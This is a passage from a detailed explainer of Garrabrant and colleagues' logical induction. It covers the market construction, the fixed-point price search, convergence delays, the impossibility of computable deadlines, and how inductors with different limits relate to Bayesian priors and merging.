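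Suppose a copy with a budget of $5 has bought ten shares of φ at 40 cents each. While φ is unsettled, it is false in some plausible worlds, where the copy has $1 left. The trader now orders four shares of ψ at 50 cents each. If φ and ψ could both be false, the full order could bring the loss to $6, so the program halves it. If φ had already been settled as true, the ten shares would be worth $10 in every plausible world. The copy would then have $11 to spend, and the full order would go through.

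A trader's capital therefore stays tied up in an unsettled sentence, however good the bet, until a proof settles the sentence or the trader sells the shares back. The trader can also free capital by buying shares that offset the risk. A share of φ and a share of not-φ are together worth a dollar in every plausible world, so a trader who buys both for 90 cents is immediately 10 cents ahead.

The program applies the cap before it has set the day's prices, so it writes the reduction into the order as a formula in those prices. In each plausible world, the formula takes the ratio of the day's possible loss to the money the copy has left. It then divides the order by the largest of these ratios, or by 1 if none is greater than 1. This keeps the order continuous in the prices and uses only operations that traders are allowed.

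The rule is stricter than an ordinary credit limit because the copy stops trading permanently once the original trader's loss would have reached the budget in some plausible world. In the example, the halved order is the $5 copy's last, even if the process proves φ the next day. Copies with budgets of $7 or more trade as if they had no cap. By definition, a trader that exploits the market has limited possible losses, so its copies with budgets above that limit trade exactly as it does.

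Traders also have to limit their own risk, as in Garrabrant and colleagues' proof that every price converges. Suppose the price of φ kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 forever. A trader could buy low and sell high, gaining at least 20 cents a share each time. But if it bought ten shares in the first round, 100 in the second, 1,000 in the third and so on, its possible losses would grow without bound, and it would not exploit the market. The trader in the proof never holds more than one share, so its possible losses stay bounded while its gains grow without bound. Such a trader would exploit the market, which the definition of a logical inductor rules out, so the price cannot swing like this forever.

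### Pooling the traders

The program next combines all the copies into a single trader. It multiplies the order of trader *k* with budget *b* by 2^−(k+b) and adds up the results:

pool's order = Σₖ Σ_b 2^−(k+b) × (order of trader *k* with budget *b*)

The first trader's $1 copy has a weight of 1/4, and the third trader's $5 copy has a weight of 1/256. Each trader has infinitely many copies, one for each budget, but on any given day the program can compute a budget above which the cap makes no difference. All of that trader's copies with larger budgets place the same order, so the program can add them in one step.

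The weights limit the pool's total loss to at most $2, because a copy with budget *b* loses at most *b* dollars and the sum of 2^−(k+b) × *b* over all traders and budgets is $2. If any copy made unlimited money, the pool would receive a fixed fraction of it and lose no more than $2 on the others, so the pool would also make unlimited money. Therefore, if the pool cannot exploit a market, no efficient trader can.

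Other positive weights also work, as long as the sum of each weight times its budget is finite. The choice of weights affects the prices, and one can read them as a kind of prior over traders.

### Finding prices at which the pool cannot gain

When the market has only one sentence to price, finding the price is simple. If the pool would buy at a low price and sell at a high one, continuity guarantees a price in between at which it does neither. If it would buy at every price, the program can set the price to $1, since a share bought for $1 never makes a profit. If it would sell at every price, the program can set the price to $0, where selling never makes a profit.

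With several sentences, the order for φ may depend on the price of ψ, so the program can't set the prices one at a time. The proof uses a rule that adjusts them all together. It raises a sentence's price by the number of shares the pool would buy at the current prices, or lowers it by the number the pool would sell, keeping the price between zero and one dollar. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that adding share counts to prices is odd, but say that it works.

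For *m* sentences, a price list is a point in an *m*-dimensional cube, and the rule moves each point to another point in the cube. Because traders' orders are continuous, nearby points move to nearby points. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that any continuous map from such a cube to itself leaves at least one point where it is. At that point, one of three things is true of each sentence:

- The pool places no order.
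- The pool buys, but the price is already $1.
- The pool sells, but the price is already zero.

The pool can't gain from any of these, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

Brouwer's theorem does not show how to find the fixed point, and its coordinates may be irrational. The program therefore searches through all lists of rational prices until it finds one where the pool gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n in any world. By continuity, such a list exists close to the fixed point. The program can check each list because the pool's order involves finitely many sentences, which have finitely many combinations of truth values. The pool gains at most 50 cents on day 1, 25 cents on day 2 and so on, so its total gain is always less than a dollar. It therefore does not exploit the market, and neither does any efficient trader.

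These figures also limit what each trader can earn. If trader *k* with budget *b* gains *G* dollars, the pool gains at least 2^−(k+b) × *G* − 2. This must be less than 1, so *G* is less than 3 × 2^(k+b). The limit is $768 for the third trader's $5 copy and has 302 digits for the thousandth trader's $1 copy.

The price search protects against every combination of true and false sentences, including those the process has already ruled out, so proofs affect prices only through the caps on losses. Suppose one trader buys a share of φ every day, another sells one every day, and the price stays at 40 cents. Until φ is settled, the buyer risks another 40 cents a day and the seller another 60, so copies with small budgets drop out on both sides. Once the process proves φ, the buyer's shares are worth a dollar each in every plausible world, and its remaining copies can trade forever. The seller now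 loses 60 cents a day in every plausible world, so its copies drop out one after another. Demand for φ rises until the price can no longer stay at 40 cents.

The program can do all this without being told what φ means. Garrabrant and colleagues note that it could receive only statements about numbered labels, such as "#92305 or #19666 is true", and still develop accurate prices for sentences of arithmetic.

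### A market with two traders

A small example shows how the weights affect the price. Suppose only two traders deal in φ. When the price is *p* dollars, the first orders 0.8 − *p* shares and the second orders 0.2 − *p*, where a negative number means a sale. The first trader therefore buys below 80 cents and sells above it, while the second does the same at 20 cents. If their weights are 1/4 and 1/8, their orders cancel when

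1/4 × (0.8 − *p*) + 1/8 × (0.2 − *p*) = 0,

which gives a price of 60 cents. The first trader then buys 0.2 shares and the second sells 0.4. After weighting, each order is for 0.05 shares.

If we swap the weights, the price is 40 cents, even though the traders and the available proofs are the same in both markets. In each market, the price is an average of 80 and 20 cents that gives one trader more weight, much as some prediction markets give more weight to richer traders.

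The weights 1/4 and 1/8 belong to the $1 copies of traders 1 and 2. Including their copies with larger budgets doubles both weights, so the price is still 60 cents. But the price later changes, even if φ is never settled. At 60 cents, the first trader risks 12 cents a day and the second risks 16, so the second trader's $1 copy runs out of budget first. The table shows the price at which the orders balance exactly.

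| Day | What changes | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only the first trader has joined | 80¢ |
| 2–7 | All copies of both traders are active | 60¢ |
| 8 | The second trader's $1 copy has only 4¢ left to risk | about 66¢ |
| 9–10 | That copy has stopped for good | 68¢ |

The price rises by 8 cents although nobody has learned anything about φ. Early prices can therefore reflect the order of the list and the size of the budgets. (The program itself may stop at a price some way from these, since it tolerates a gain to the pool of 25 cents on day 2.)

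### Running time

Garrabrant and colleagues chose their definitions to make the results clear rather than the program fast. They don't give a running time, since it depends heavily on the order in which the program lists traders and rational numbers. But the search is enormous. If the pool's order involves 30 sentences and the program tries only whole cents, there are about 10⁶⁰ price lists. To cap losses, the program must also check the plausible worlds, and a truth table for 30 basic sentences has over a billion rows. It also simulates every trader that has joined, and the polynomial bound on a single trader's running time might be *n*¹⁰⁰.

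Users also cannot direct the program's effort. Someone who cares only about Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, cannot tell the program to concentrate on related sentences. It does nothing like what Garrabrant and colleagues call "thinking about what to think about".

A better program could avoid some of this waste, but no logical inductor for a theory like Peano arithmetic can be as fast as its traders. We can show this with χ, the sentence that is true exactly when its own price on a given day is below 50 cents. Suppose a program could compute the market's prices in polynomial time. A trader could then run that program to learn the price of χ before placing an order. If the price will be below 50 cents, the trader buys one share, and otherwise it sells one. The number of shares is fixed before the trader submits the order, so the order does not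 depend on the listed prices and meets the continuity requirement.

Such a trader could exploit the market, just as one with a sharp cutoff would. A logical inductor's prices must therefore take longer than polynomial time to compute.

### How long an error can last

Prices can also take a very long time to become accurate. Suppose φ is a theorem that the process has already listed, and only two traders trade it. At any price *p*, trader 1 sells *p* shares and trader 20 buys 1 − *p* shares. Trader 1's copies have a combined weight of 1/2, and trader 20's about one in a million, so the price of φ starts at about 0.0002 cents.

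At that price trader 1 sells hardly anything, so it loses only about 0.0002 cents a day, and its $1 copy lasts about 524,000 days. When that copy stops, trader 1's weight halves, the price roughly doubles, and trader 1 loses its next dollar about twice as fast. The price reaches 50 cents after about 1,050,000 days, or nearly 2,900 years, and passes 99 cents fewer than 150 days later. Other traders in the full list might correct the price sooner, but none of them is guaranteed to come early in the list.

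The general limit on traders' gains does provide a very weak bound. Suppose trader *k* starts after φ has been proved and buys 1 − *p* shares a day at price *p*, gaining (1 − *p*)² each time without risk. Its $1 copy gains less than 6 × 2^k dollars in total, so the price can be 90 cents or less on fewer than 600 × 2^k days after the trader joins. For trader 20, that is about 629 million days. The bound limits only the number of these low-price days, and some could come very late.

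Slow proofs cause a further delay because they tie up capital. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any sequence of theorems a program can write down efficiently, a logical inductor's price for the *n*th theorem on day *n* approaches $1 as *n* grows, no matter how long the proofs take. They call this result provability induction. The basic trader in their proof buys a share when the price is too low, waits until the theorem is settled, and then looks for another underpriced share.

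Suppose all the theorems are underpriced, and the process settles the first on day 1, the second on day 10, the third on day 100 and so on. This trader buys the first theorem on day 1 and the second on day 2. On day 11 it can buy the eleventh, which the process will settle on day ten billion. By then the trader has completed only three bets. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that they designed these traders to make the proofs easy, and that a cleverer trader could profit faster. Still, the theorem does not specify how soon the market must correct the underpricing.

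### Why no program can set a deadline for every sentence

One might hope for a program that takes any sentence and returns a deadline, meaning a day after which its price is reliable. For theories such as Peano arithmetic, this is impossible. To see why, we can ask for very little. After the deadline, the price only has to be above 50 cents if the theory proves the sentence and below 50 cents if the theory refutes it. With such a program, we could do the following for any sentence φ:

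1. Run the program to get the deadline.
2. Compute the market's price for φ on the day after it.
3. Put φ in one pile if the price is above 50 cents, and in another pile if it is not.

Each step would end in finite time, because the market and the deadline are both computable. Every theorem would end up in the first pile and every refutable sentence in the second, while independent sentences could go in either. But no program can separate the provable sentences of arithmetic from the refutable ones, which is also why no program can produce a coherent price list. The deadline program therefore cannot exist.

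Garrabrant and colleagues prove a version that requires deadlines only for theorems, but for every degree of accuracy. Suppose a program could return a day after which the price of φ is above 99 cents if φ is a theorem, another day for 99.9 cents, and so on. We could then run two searches side by side, one for a proof of φ and the other for a missed deadline, such as a price of 99 cents or less after the deadline for exceeding 99 cents.

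If φ is a theorem, the first search succeeds and the second never does. If φ is not a theorem, its limit price in a logical inductor is below $1, so the price eventually misses a deadline and the second search succeeds. Running both searches would therefore determine whether any sentence is provable, which no program can do for a theory of this kind.

The obstacle comes from arithmetic rather than from the market. The two-pile argument applies to any computable method whose prices end up on the right side of 50 cents, even one that prices every sentence at zero until a proof appears, because no program can predict how long to wait for a proof.

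The result still allows deadlines for some sentences. For any single theorem, there is a last day on which its price is below 99 cents, even if we don't know which day. Deadlines may also be possible for a limited family of sentences whose answers a program can calculate, such as claims about the digits of π. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between how long a logical inductor takes to compute its prices and how quickly those prices approach their limits, but they leave it to others to quantify.

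### Day 23 and the value of guarantees about the limit

A critic might object that guarantees about the limit give us no reason to trust today's prices. The strongest support for this objection is that someone could ruin every price on day 23 and the market would still meet the criterion.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove this by comparing the original market with one whose prices differ on finitely many days. If a trader exploits one market, we can build a trader for the other whose program contains the first market's prices on those days as constants. After the last altered day, the two traders place identical orders, so their gains can differ only by a bounded amount from trades on the altered days. The second trader therefore also makes unlimited money at limited risk, which means that either both markets are logical inductors or neither is.

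On day 23, a trader could buy a million shares of "1+1=2" for nothing and later collect a million dollars. The criterion allows this because the gain is finite, and it forbids only unlimited gains.

The program's prices are also unreliable on any given day. It prices only the finitely many sentences in the pool's order and sets the price of every other sentence to zero, so infinitely many theorems have a price of zero each day.

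Results about timing do not establish when prices become accurate. Provability induction guarantees that the price of the *n*th theorem is close to $1 on day *n*, but only from some unknown day on. Before that day, the prices could be anything. After it, the market can learn faster than one theorem a day. If a program can efficiently list a sequence of theorems, it can also list every second or every tenth one, and applying provability induction to these lists shows that the market eventually prices two or ten new theorems a day correctly. It can even reach the theorem numbered 10*n*³ + 3 by day *n*, but the day on which this faster learning starts is also unknown.

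Garrabrant and colleagues largely accept the criticism and write that logical inductors have "abysmal runtime and uncomputable convergence bounds". They defend logical induction by comparing it with Solomonoff's theory of induction, which predicts sequences by weighing every computable hypothesis according to its simplicity. No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method, but its basic idea of consulting many experts, rewarding accurate ones and penalising complex ones is now common in statistics and machine learning. Garrabrant and colleagues hope logical induction will play a similar role for reasoning about logic, and that scientists will be able to compare practical methods with it.

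"Logical Induction" also notes that each of Solomonoff's experts has to predict everything that will happen, whereas a trader can correct the prices of φ and not-φ without predicting which is true. A practical method could combine many small checks of this kind.

This is a good defence of the criterion as an ideal, but it does not justify relying on the price of a sentence on a particular day. No deadline can cover every sentence, so the lack of one is not a fault in logical induction. But logical induction also lacks useful bounds for simpler families of sentences, where nothing rules them out.

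The objection is also stronger against the criterion than against the program. The criterion allows a million-dollar mistake on day 23, while the program's prices limit the pool's total gain to less than a dollar. Someone who wants guarantees about particular days would therefore do better to study a specific program and its list of traders than to rely on the criterion alone.

### Other classes of traders

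Garrabrant and colleagues explain that the construction also works for traders limited to linear instead of polynomial time. The only change is that the program lists pairs with linear time limits.

A market built to withstand only linear-time traders has fewer guarantees. A polynomial-time trader can look ahead on day *n* to theorem number *n*², since *n*² steps are still polynomial. A linear-time trader may be unable to write that theorem down, so the argument that the market will learn to price it by day *n* no longer works.

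Garrabrant and colleagues also suggest changing what traders may do. Traders' orders could be simpler functions of the prices, built from straight-line segments. A trader could specify a range of acceptable orders instead of a single one. Traders could also receive random samples instead of the prices, with each sentence true in a sample with probability equal to its price. In that case, the criterion would require that, with probability 1, no trader exploits the market.

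Without any time limit on traders, the argument with χ applies to every computable market, because a trader can take as long as it needs to run the market's program. So for theories such as Peano arithmetic, no computable market can withstand all computable traders.

An uncomputable market can meet the criterion even when no program can list the traders, because the construction needs only that a numbered list of them exists. The list could even include a trader that recognises every theorem on the first day. That trader would not force all prices to the truth at once, because it would have only a fixed weight in the pool, and the criterion limits its total gain but does not require it to be zero.

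The construction also extends beyond logic. In Garrabrant and colleagues' example, some of the basic sentences could describe pixels in a webcam image. As the process revealed more images, the market would learn to predict patterns in the video and could learn arithmetic at the same time.

More generally, the possible worlds can be the points of any compact metric space, such as the infinite sequences of numbers between 0 and 1. Each day the market sets a probability distribution over the points, and new evidence rules some points out. Traders buy contracts whose payoffs vary continuously from point to point, instead of shares in sentences. Each contract costs its average payoff under the market's distribution.

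The caps and the pool work as before, but a more general fixed-point theorem replaces Brouwer's. It guarantees that each day there is a distribution over the points still possible under which the pool's contract costs at least as much as it could pay at any of them, so the pool cannot gain. All of the day's prices come from this distribution, so they obey the laws of probability every day and not just in the limit. This version does not address how a program could compute the distribution.

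## When two reasoners with different priors must agree

A Bayesian reasoner starts from a prior, the probability distribution she holds before seeing any evidence, and revises it by conditioning on what she learns. If two Bayesians see the same evidence and still disagree, their priors must differ. Two logical inductors over the same theory also receive the same evidence, because both work from the same list of proofs, but they can price the same sentence differently. The difference between their prices disappears in the limit if the theory proves or refutes the sentence, but it may last forever if the theory does neither.

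### What plays the part of a prior

Some philosophers hoped to derive a single correct prior from logic. John Maynard Keynes in 1921 and Rudolf Carnap in 1950 tried to calculate from logical form alone how strongly one sentence supports another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, the general view now is that this cannot work, partly because it seems to give many hypotheses unreasonable prior probabilities. Two reasoners can therefore obey all the axioms of probability and still have different priors.

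In Solomonoff's theory of induction, the weights on the hypotheses are an explicit prior, since each can be read as the probability that the hypothesis is right. The weights on a logical inductor's traders can't be read this way. A trader that exchanges φ for "not not-φ" whenever their prices differ doesn't need to estimate the probability of φ, and its weight only determines how far it can move prices. The weights still act partly as a prior, since swapping the weights of two traders can move a price from 60 cents to 40. Prices also depend on the rest of the program, including the order in which it lists traders and the order in which it tries out prices.

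A Bayesian's prior, together with the evidence, determines all her later distributions. A logical inductor's opening prices are not a prior in this sense, because if we change its prices on finitely many days, it remains a logical inductor with the same limit prices. Suppose P and Q are two inductors with different limits, and we replace Q's prices on the first million days with P's. The two markets would have identical prices for a million days but still converge to different limits. Two markets can also disagree about everything for a million days and converge to the same limits.

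### Agreement on decidable sentences

Every logical inductor's prices for decidable sentences approach the truth, so P and Q agree on all of these sentences in the limit. However, no program can compute for each sentence when their prices will be close.

For some sequences of sentences, they must also agree in a timely manner. Provability induction covers any sequence of theorems that a program can write down efficiently, so P and Q both price the *n*th theorem near $1 on day *n*. Garrabrant and colleagues extend this to portfolios. If a program can efficiently write down a sequence of portfolios of bounded size, each worth exactly *b* dollars in every consistent world, then the day-*n* price of the *n*th portfolio approaches *b*.

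For example, the program prg always outputs 0, 1 or 2, so exactly one of "prg(*n*) = 0", "prg(*n*) = 1" and "prg(*n*) = 2" is true. On day *n*, the three prices must add up to about a dollar in both markets, even if running prg on *n* will take far longer than *n* days. This constraint fixes only the total, so P's prices might be 50, 30 and 20 cents while Q's are 10, 10 and 80.

Markets can also agree on a frequency. Garrabrant and colleagues consider a sequence of claims that a certain decimal digit of π is a 7, where the Ackermann function gives the digit's position. Each claim is decidable, but the function grows so fast that nobody could compute the digits. If the digits are as unpredictable as they look, any logical inductor's price for the *n*th claim on day *n* approaches 10 cents as *n* grows.

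The exact condition uses weightings, which give each claim a weight between 0 and 1 so that the weights add up to infinity. An efficient program must produce the formula for the *n*th weight, which may depend continuously on the market's prices up to day *n*. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency 10% if the weighted share of true claims tends to 10% under every such weighting. This means no efficient way of selecting claims picks out a group with more or fewer sevens. If the price kept falling to 8 cents, a trader could exploit the market by buying at those times, holding at most one undecided share at a time. About one in ten of its shares would pay a dollar, so it would gain about 2 cents a share on average.

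Because the weights may depend on a market's own prices, a sequence can be pseudorandom relative to P but not Q. Sam Eisenstat asked whether averaging the prices of two logical inductors always produces another logical inductor. *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* shows that it does not, using a pair of markets as a counterexample. On every sufficiently late day, these two markets also price some decidable sentences differently.

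Let P be any logical inductor over Peano arithmetic, and let χₙ be true exactly when P's price for χₙ on day *n* is below 50 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this price approaches 50 cents as *n* grows, staying so close that efficient traders can't predict which side it will fall on. We build Q by the usual construction, but give its traders enough time to run P's program. These traders include all the polynomial-time ones, so Q is also a logical inductor. A trader in Q can compute P's price to determine whether χₙ is true, so Q's day-*n* price for χₙ approaches $1 when χₙ is true and $0 when it is false. The day-*n* prices in P and Q therefore stay almost 50 cents apart, although the two prices for any single χₙ agree later.

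The average of the two prices is about 75 cents when χₙ is true and about 25 cents when it is false. A trader who buys when the average is near 75 cents and sells when it is near 25 gains about 25 cents each time, so the averaged market is not a logical inductor.

| Sentences | Limit prices of P and Q | Prices of the *n*th sentence on day *n* |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiently listed theorems | both $1 | both close to $1 |
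| Decidable, and pseudorandom with frequency *p* relative to both markets | both $1 or both zero | both close to *p* |
| Other decidable sentences | both $1 or both zero | may differ |
| Independent sentences | may differ | may differ |

### Bounds on the price of an independent sentence

A theory neither proves nor refutes an independent sentence, but the logical induction criterion still limits the sentence's price. The basic result, which Garrabrant and colleagues call non-dogmatism, is that a sentence's limit price is below $1 unless the theory proves it and above $0 unless the theory refutes it.

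The proof uses much the same trader as the earlier example, in which the price of an independent sentence halves every day. The trader buys one share of an unrefuted sentence when its price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, and so on. It therefore exploits any market where that price tends to zero. By the same argument applied to the negation, a price cannot tend to $1 unless the theory proves the sentence.

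The result resembles Cromwell's rule in statistics, which Dennis Lindley named after Oliver Cromwell's plea to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". The rule forbids probabilities of 0 and 1 for anything that logic has not settled, because Bayes' theorem cannot move a probability away from either value. A logical inductor may assign 0 or 1 to such a statement on particular days, but its limit price for the statement is strictly between them.

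The Occam bounds say how close to zero or $1 the limit can come. Let κ(φ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ. For every logical inductor there is a positive constant *C* such that

P∞(φ) ≥ *C* × 2^−κ(φ) if the theory does not refute φ, and

P∞(φ) ≤ 1 − *C* × 2^−κ(φ) if the theory does not prove φ,

where P∞(φ) is the limit price of φ. If *C* were one half, an unrefuted sentence that a 20-bit program can print would cost at least one two-millionth of a dollar in the limit. Simple sentences therefore have a higher guaranteed minimum than complicated ones.

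We can see where the bound comes from by supposing that no *C* works. Then for every number *k*, some unrefuted sentence φ has a limit price below 2^−κ(φ)/*k*. A trader with one dollar can set aside 2^−*l* dollars for each program of length *l*. (These amounts add up to at most a dollar if no program is the beginning of another.) When a program prints a sentence whose price is less than 1/*k* of the amount set aside for that program, the trader spends that amount on the sentence and gets more than *k* shares. At least one sentence it buys is unrefuted, so in some plausible world the trader gains more than *k* − 1 dollars while risking only one.

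One trader can combine these strategies for *k* = 4, 16, 64 and so on, scaling them down to a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on. It risks a dollar in total, but its possible gains exceed 2 − 1, 4 − 1, 8 − 1 dollars and so on, without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues use families of traders like this in their proofs.

Neither result forces two inductors together, since very different limit prices can satisfy the bounds, and *C* may be different for each market.

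A related result covers predictions about data. Here the language also includes atoms b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on, which are basic sentences that the theory does not mention. They could stand for the results of unobserved coin tosses. Each string of bits then corresponds to a sentence. For example, 01101 corresponds to "not-b₁ and b₂ and b₃ and not-b₄ and b₅".

The universal semimeasure M assigns each string the probability that a universal computer, running coin tosses as its program, prints an output beginning with that string. If a 30-bit program prints zeros forever, M assigns every string of zeros a probability of at least 2^−30, however long the string. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that limit prices dominate M, meaning that for some positive constant *C*, the limit price of every string is at least *C* times its probability under M. If this failed, a trader could buy strings priced far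 below their probabilities under M. It can estimate those probabilities from below by running programs for longer and longer. If it bought only at prices below 1/*k* of those probabilities, its shares would be worth more than *k* times what it paid, on an average weighted by M, so they would be worth that much for at least one sequence.

M does not dominate the limit prices in return. Suppose we number all programs and call a sequence of bits correct if its bit is 1 for every program that halts with output 1 and 0 for every program that halts with output 0. The other bits can be anything. A program can list these requirements, and they are consistent, so the limit prices give the correct sequences a positive total probability, but M gives them zero. If M gave them a positive probability, one could find a finite set of opening strings that carries most of that probability and choose each further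 bit by majority vote among the likely continuations. This would yield a program that separates the programs that output 1 from those that output 0, and no such program exists.

### True universal claims that stay below a dollar

The price of the general claim that prg outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input stays below $1, even though the price of each instance approaches $1. The same happens with the consistency of Peano arithmetic. For any computable function *f*, however fast it grows, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the day-*n* price of "no proof of a contradiction from Peano arithmetic has *f*(*n*) symbols or fewer" approaches $1. But if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove "Peano arithmetic is consistent", so the price of that sentence stays below $1 in the limit. In some completions, a proof of a contradiction exists, with a nonstandard number as its length, and no theorem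 rules them out.

A reply in the forum discussion *Updating on the observations "ϕ(n) for all 0≤n≤N", the probability of ∀nϕ(n)* claims that no other method can reach $1 either. Garrabrant and colleagues cite an impossibility result by Sawin and Demski (2013), who showed that the prior proposed in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* has no computable approximation. That prior satisfies Gaifman's condition, which requires the probability of a universal claim to equal the limit, as *k* grows, of the probability that its first *k* instances are all true.

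A short argument, separate from Sawin and Demski's proof, shows why computable prices with coherent limits cannot satisfy Gaifman's condition. Let γ be the sentence "For every day *k*, there is a later day when γ costs less than 50 cents." Then γ is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents on infinitely many days.

Suppose γ is true. For each *k*, a program can find a day after *k* on which γ costs less than 50 cents, so the theory proves every instance of γ. By Gaifman's condition, the limit price of γ is $1. But then γ costs less than 50 cents on only finitely many days, so γ is false.

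Suppose instead that γ is false. Then from some day *K* on, γ's price is never below 50 cents. This is also a universal claim, and a program can check each instance by computing one day's price, so Gaifman's condition gives the claim a limit price of $1. The claim contradicts γ, so coherence gives γ a limit price of zero, which is impossible if γ's price never falls below 50 cents after day *K*.

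Both assumptions lead to a contradiction, so no computable market can have coherent limits and satisfy Gaifman's condition.

### Two inductors with different limits

The criterion permits a range of prices for an independent sentence, but this alone does not prove that two inductors can have different limits. We can prove that they can by using the atoms b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on, in an argument that Garrabrant and colleagues do not give.

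Suppose the theory is a set of propositional axioms, and the deductive process lists only sentences that don't contain the atoms b₁, b₂, …. Given any logical inductor P, we can define a second market Q by exchanging some of these atoms with their negations. Q's price for a sentence is P's price for that sentence after the exchange. If we exchange only b₁, for example, Q's price for "b₁ and φ" is P's price for "not-b₁ and φ", provided that φ does not contain b₁.

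Q is also a logical inductor. Suppose some trader could exploit it. A second trader could then make the corresponding trades in P at the same prices, buying "not-b₁ and φ" whenever the first buys "b₁ and φ". The second trader's net worth in any world would equal the first's in the world where the exchanged atoms have the opposite truth values. The atoms never appear in the process's output, so if one of these worlds is plausible, the other is too. The two traders would therefore have the same set of possible net worths, and the second would exploit P, which is impossible because P is a logical inductor.

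P and Q might still have the same limits. If every exchange left all limit prices unchanged, any two strings of the same length would have the same limit price, because exchanging the atoms where they differ turns one string into the other. Each string of *n* bits would then cost 2^−*n* dollars. But domination keeps the price of every string of zeros, however long, above some fixed amount. If that amount were 2^−31 dollars, a string of 32 zeros could not cost 2^−32 dollars. So at least one exchange must produce an inductor with different limits.

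Atoms that the theory does not mention also help us construct different limits for any independent sentence of the original theory. Suppose φ is the sentence "Peano arithmetic is consistent" and its limit price in P is 50 cents. The limit prices of "σ and not-φ" over all 1,024 ten-bit strings σ add up to 50 cents, so at least one of them is less than 0.05 cents.

Now condition P on "σ or φ", and keep only the prices of sentences that contain none of the atoms. By closure under conditioning, the conditional prices form a logical inductor for the theory with "σ or φ" as an extra axiom. This axiom rules out nothing that the original language can express, since any plausible world can satisfy it by giving the atoms the values in σ. The remaining prices are therefore a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic itself. The limit price of φ is now

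0.5 / (0.5 + 0.0005) ≈ 0.999,

or 99.9 cents. By conditioning on "τ or not-φ" instead, where τ is a string for which "τ and φ" is equally cheap, we get another inductor in which φ costs about 0.1 cents. With longer strings, we can bring the two prices as close to $1 and zero as we like. Two logical inductors can therefore receive the same proofs forever and end up almost certain of opposite answers, while both come to trust Peano arithmetic for proofs of any given length.

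### How freely the limits can vary

The forum post *what are universal inductors again* describes universal inductors, which price claims about an infinite sequence of bits without any axioms. One can turn a universal inductor into an inductor for a given theory by matching bits to the theory's sentences and conditioning on the bits that correspond to theorems.

The limits of universal inductors are dense under pointwise convergence. This means that for any probability distribution over bit sequences, any finite set of claims about finitely many bits, and any margin of error, some inductor's limit prices for those claims are within that margin of the distribution's probabilities. For example, some inductor's limit price for b₁ is within a cent of 83 cents.

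The exchange of atoms suggests a proof. More generally, we can recode the bits, replacing each atom with a short formula in the old atoms. If the recoding pairs off old and new sequences one to one, and a program can translate sentences quickly, an inductor remains an inductor. To bring b₁ to about 83 cents, we proceed as follows:

1. By domination, part of the limit distribution is spread as thinly as fair coin tosses. Using a standard theorem of measure theory, we can find an opening string after which no single infinite sequence has a conditional probability of more than, say, half a percent.
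2. We condition on that string and renumber the remaining bits. The result is still an inductor.
3. We divide the sequences by their first *N* bits, with *N* large enough that each class has a probability below 1%, and put classes into one group until it holds about 83%.
4. We recode the sequences so that the new b₁ is true exactly for that group.

With more groups, the same procedure handles any finite set of claims.

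Inductors' limits are dense, but they don't include every distribution, and they are not dense under stricter notions of closeness that involve infinitely many bits at once. There are only countably many programs, and so only countably many computable markets. Each limit distribution gives positive probability to at most countably many individual sequences, so only countably many sequences have positive probability under at least one inductor's limit. Choose a sequence outside this set. The distribution that gives it probability 1 is not close to any inductor's limit on that event, because every such limit gives the sequence probability 0. Most weighted averages of two different limits are also not limits of any inductor, since there are uncountably many such averages and only countably many limits.

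*No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* proves that a reasoner that used the limit prices as its prior from the first day would violate the logical induction criterion. Suppose a market's prices never change. A trader goes through all finite strings of bits in turn, each day selling the previous day's shares and buying a dollar's worth of shares in the next string. It always sells at the price it paid, so it never risks more than a dollar.

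The prices of all strings of *m* bits add up to $1, since otherwise a trader could profit from the inconsistency. If we start with the empty string and keep adding whichever bit gives the cheaper string, the first *m* bits cost at most 2^−*m* dollars. A dollar then buys at least 2^*m* shares. In the world where the atoms follow this sequence, the trader is ahead by at least $1,023 when it holds the ten-bit string and by over a million dollars when it holds the twenty-bit string. Its possible gains have no limit, so the trader exploits the market.

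The result applies to every constant price list, including an inductor's own limit prices. It does not determine whether two inductors agree, but it shows that the criterion restricts both the limits of prices and how prices approach them.

*No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* treats this as a sign that the criterion may be too strong, and suggests two weaker definitions of exploitation. One would count unlimited gains only if they occur in a set of worlds with positive probability. The other would require the trader's net worth to tend to infinity, whereas this trader's is usually −$1 in the chosen world, with occasional spikes. A commenter sketches an argument that constant prices are also exploitable under the second definition. A trader can build a chain of ever longer conjunctions, in which the *n*th costs at most 2^−*n* dollars, and spend 2^−*n* dollars on it. The trader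 spends at most a dollar in total and gets at least one share of each. If all the conjunctions are true, its holdings grow by at least a dollar at every step.

### How Bayesian opinions merge

Bayesian results about reasoners with different priors rely on data that both reasoners observe. Suppose two people watch a series of trials with an unknown success rate. One has a Beta(1,1) prior, under which all rates between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The other has a Beta(10,1) prior, which favours rates near 1, as if she had started with the first prior and then seen nine successes. With a Beta(*a*,*b*) prior, the probability of success on the next trial after *s* successes in *n* trials is (*a* + *s*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*).

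| Trials | Successes | Beta(1,1) | Beta(10,1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.909 | 0.409 |
| 10 | 7 | 0.667 | 0.810 | 0.143 |
| 100 | 70 | 0.696 | 0.721 | 0.025 |
| 10,000 | 7,000 | 0.7000 | 0.7002 | 0.0003 |

The formula shows how much data is enough to bring the two forecasts within any given distance of each other, but the logical induction criterion provides no comparable figure.

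A third person who is certain that the trials are tosses of a fair coin will say 0.5 after any number of trials. She gives probability zero to a long-run success rate between 60% and 80%, and conditioning cannot raise a probability of zero.

Blackwell and Dubins (1962) proved a general theorem that excludes such cases. Suppose the distribution that generates the data is absolutely continuous with respect to a reasoner's prior, meaning that every event with probability zero under the prior also has probability zero under that distribution. Then, with probability 1, her forecasts come arbitrarily close to the correct ones for all future events at once. If two reasoners' priors both meet this condition, their forecasts merge.

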